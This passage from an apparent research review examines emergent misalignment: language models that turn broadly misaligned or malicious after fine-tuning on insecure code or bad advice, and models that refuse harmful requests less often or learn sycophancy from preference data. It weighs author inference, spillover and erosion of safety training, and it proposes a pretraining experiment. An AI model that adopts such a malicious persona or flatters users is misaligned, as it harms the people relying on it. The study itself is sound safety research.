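In versions of Qwen2.5-Coder not trained on insecure code, the figure rose from 51% at half a billion parameters to 59% at 14 billion, then fell to 55% at 32 billion. The rise would fit the idea that larger models recognise more of what is wrong with the code, but the drop at 32 billion does not.

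Much of the early change in these models isn't specific to harm. Nadaf found that the effect of the first step predicted later changes in the probability of misaligned answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but the security-class data showed the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Betley and colleagues found that the probabilities of misaligned choices changed rapidly early in training, whether the model was trained on secure or insecure code.

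Zhang and colleagues compared internal states before and after fine-tuning and found a broader kind of spillover. The main directions of change on the training prompts could reconstruct the changes on test prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9. Test prompts whose states overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed in more similar ways. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in a middle layer, compared with 3% for random directions, but only 26% in the last layer.

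This agrees with Li and colleagues' evidence on format. Both help to explain where a change appears, but not why the change is towards malice.

### How much is lost safety training

Zhang and colleagues also tested the erosion account. For each question, they compared how harmless the misaligned model's answers were with how harmless its pretrained base model's answers were. If fine-tuning had only removed the safety training, both models should have done badly on the same questions.

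The correlation averaged 0.30 on both larger question sets, so the base model's scores accounted for about 9% of the variation. Even this may overstate the role of erosion, because some questions tend to produce harmful answers from almost any model. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each misaligned model with a base model from another family. But base models follow instructions poorly, which would have made a real similarity harder to see.

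Other controls also suggest that erosion plays a limited part in emergent misalignment. Training on good answers to the same prompts did not raise average misalignment across eight open models, and the helpful-only GPT-4o became misaligned even though it had never learned to refuse. Erosion explains the drop in refusals after harmless fine-tuning much better, because the models still recognise harmful requests but refuse them less often.

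Author inference best explains the insecure-code results in GPT-4o and the effect of speaker labels. It also fits the old bird names, which are evidence of when the writer lived rather than of malice. Spillover is more convincing for refusal, because different kinds of refusal share internal components and explaining them doesn't seem to require a change of author. Neither explains much about Gemini's date confusion, which a student model picked up from answers that rarely mentioned dates.

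The sycophancy that Olmo 3 learned from preference pairs shows how similar the explanations can be. Training on those pairs moves the model towards the preferred writer, as author inference predicts, but does so through ordinary optimisation on many small differences in the text.

### Pretraining or post-training

Several results suggest that pretraining supplies much of what these links depend on. Betley and colleagues conclude from their insecure-code experiments on a base model that emergent misalignment doesn't require post-training. OpenAI found the toxic persona latent with an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model. Zhang and colleagues used a base model's internal states to partly predict which questions would bring out harm. *Alignment Pretraining* reports experiments in which changing only the pretraining text about AI changed how the post-trained model behaved. Nadaf cites work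 by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that traces persona directions back into pretraining.

Nadaf's directions come from a post-trained model and overlap with the assistant direction, so post-training may have created or sharpened them. Nadaf proposes extracting them again from the base model and from checkpoints between the stages of post-training, which would take little compute compared with training a new model.

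In other cases, post-training data clearly created the link. Nothing in ordinary text connects the name Michael with the 19th century, and models made that connection only after training on a dataset in which Michael got the old bird names. OpenAI's reward for a playful style made mentions of goblins more common even without the Nerdy prompt. With Olmo 3, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data made sycophancy fall instead of rise. Post-training also changed the direction that best controls refusal in Llama-3.1-8B.

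These findings are compatible because a feature and its link to a cue can have different origins. The model had presumably learned how 19th-century writers sound long before Michael appeared in its fine-tuning data. Pretraining could likewise supply a malicious persona and some resemblance between kinds of harm, while post-training determines which prompts bring the persona out. For insecure code, the evidence favours a link that is weak after pretraining and much stronger after fine-tuning.

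Which pretraining text matters is less clear. Recent base models were trained on stories about hostile AI, conversations with chatbots and discussions of emergent misalignment itself. Any of these could teach a model to associate bad advice from an assistant with a desire to rule the world. Ordinary writing about criminals and medical frauds might also be enough.

A model trained on none of the modern material would help to separate these possibilities. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. The training text came to 260 billion tokens, according to *talkie 13b*, talkie-lm's collection of the models on Hugging Face. The developers also released a second model, trained on modern text with the same architecture and amount of computation.

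Researchers could fine-tune Talkie and its modern twin on the same bad advice about health or money, limited to subjects a writer in 1930 would have known. If modern text about AI creates the link between bad advice and broader misalignment, the twin should become much more broadly misaligned than Talkie. If both change equally, older writing about people would be enough to create that link. Test questions about AI would need to be replaced, since Talkie's training text predates AI, but questions from someone who is bored or tired of their husband could stay.

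Insecure code would be a poor choice for this experiment. Talkie can write some correct Python after seeing a few examples, as Levine and colleagues showed, but it lacks the background to recognise a security hole. Training on insecure code would therefore give it little evidence about the author's intentions.

The base versions would also be safer to compare than the chat version. Talkie's instruction data came from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but the developers then applied preference training with a language model as the judge. That judge may have passed on a modern idea of how an assistant behaves. Even with the base versions, a difference between the twins wouldn't prove that writing about AI was responsible, because web text differs from 1920s books and newspapers in many other ways.
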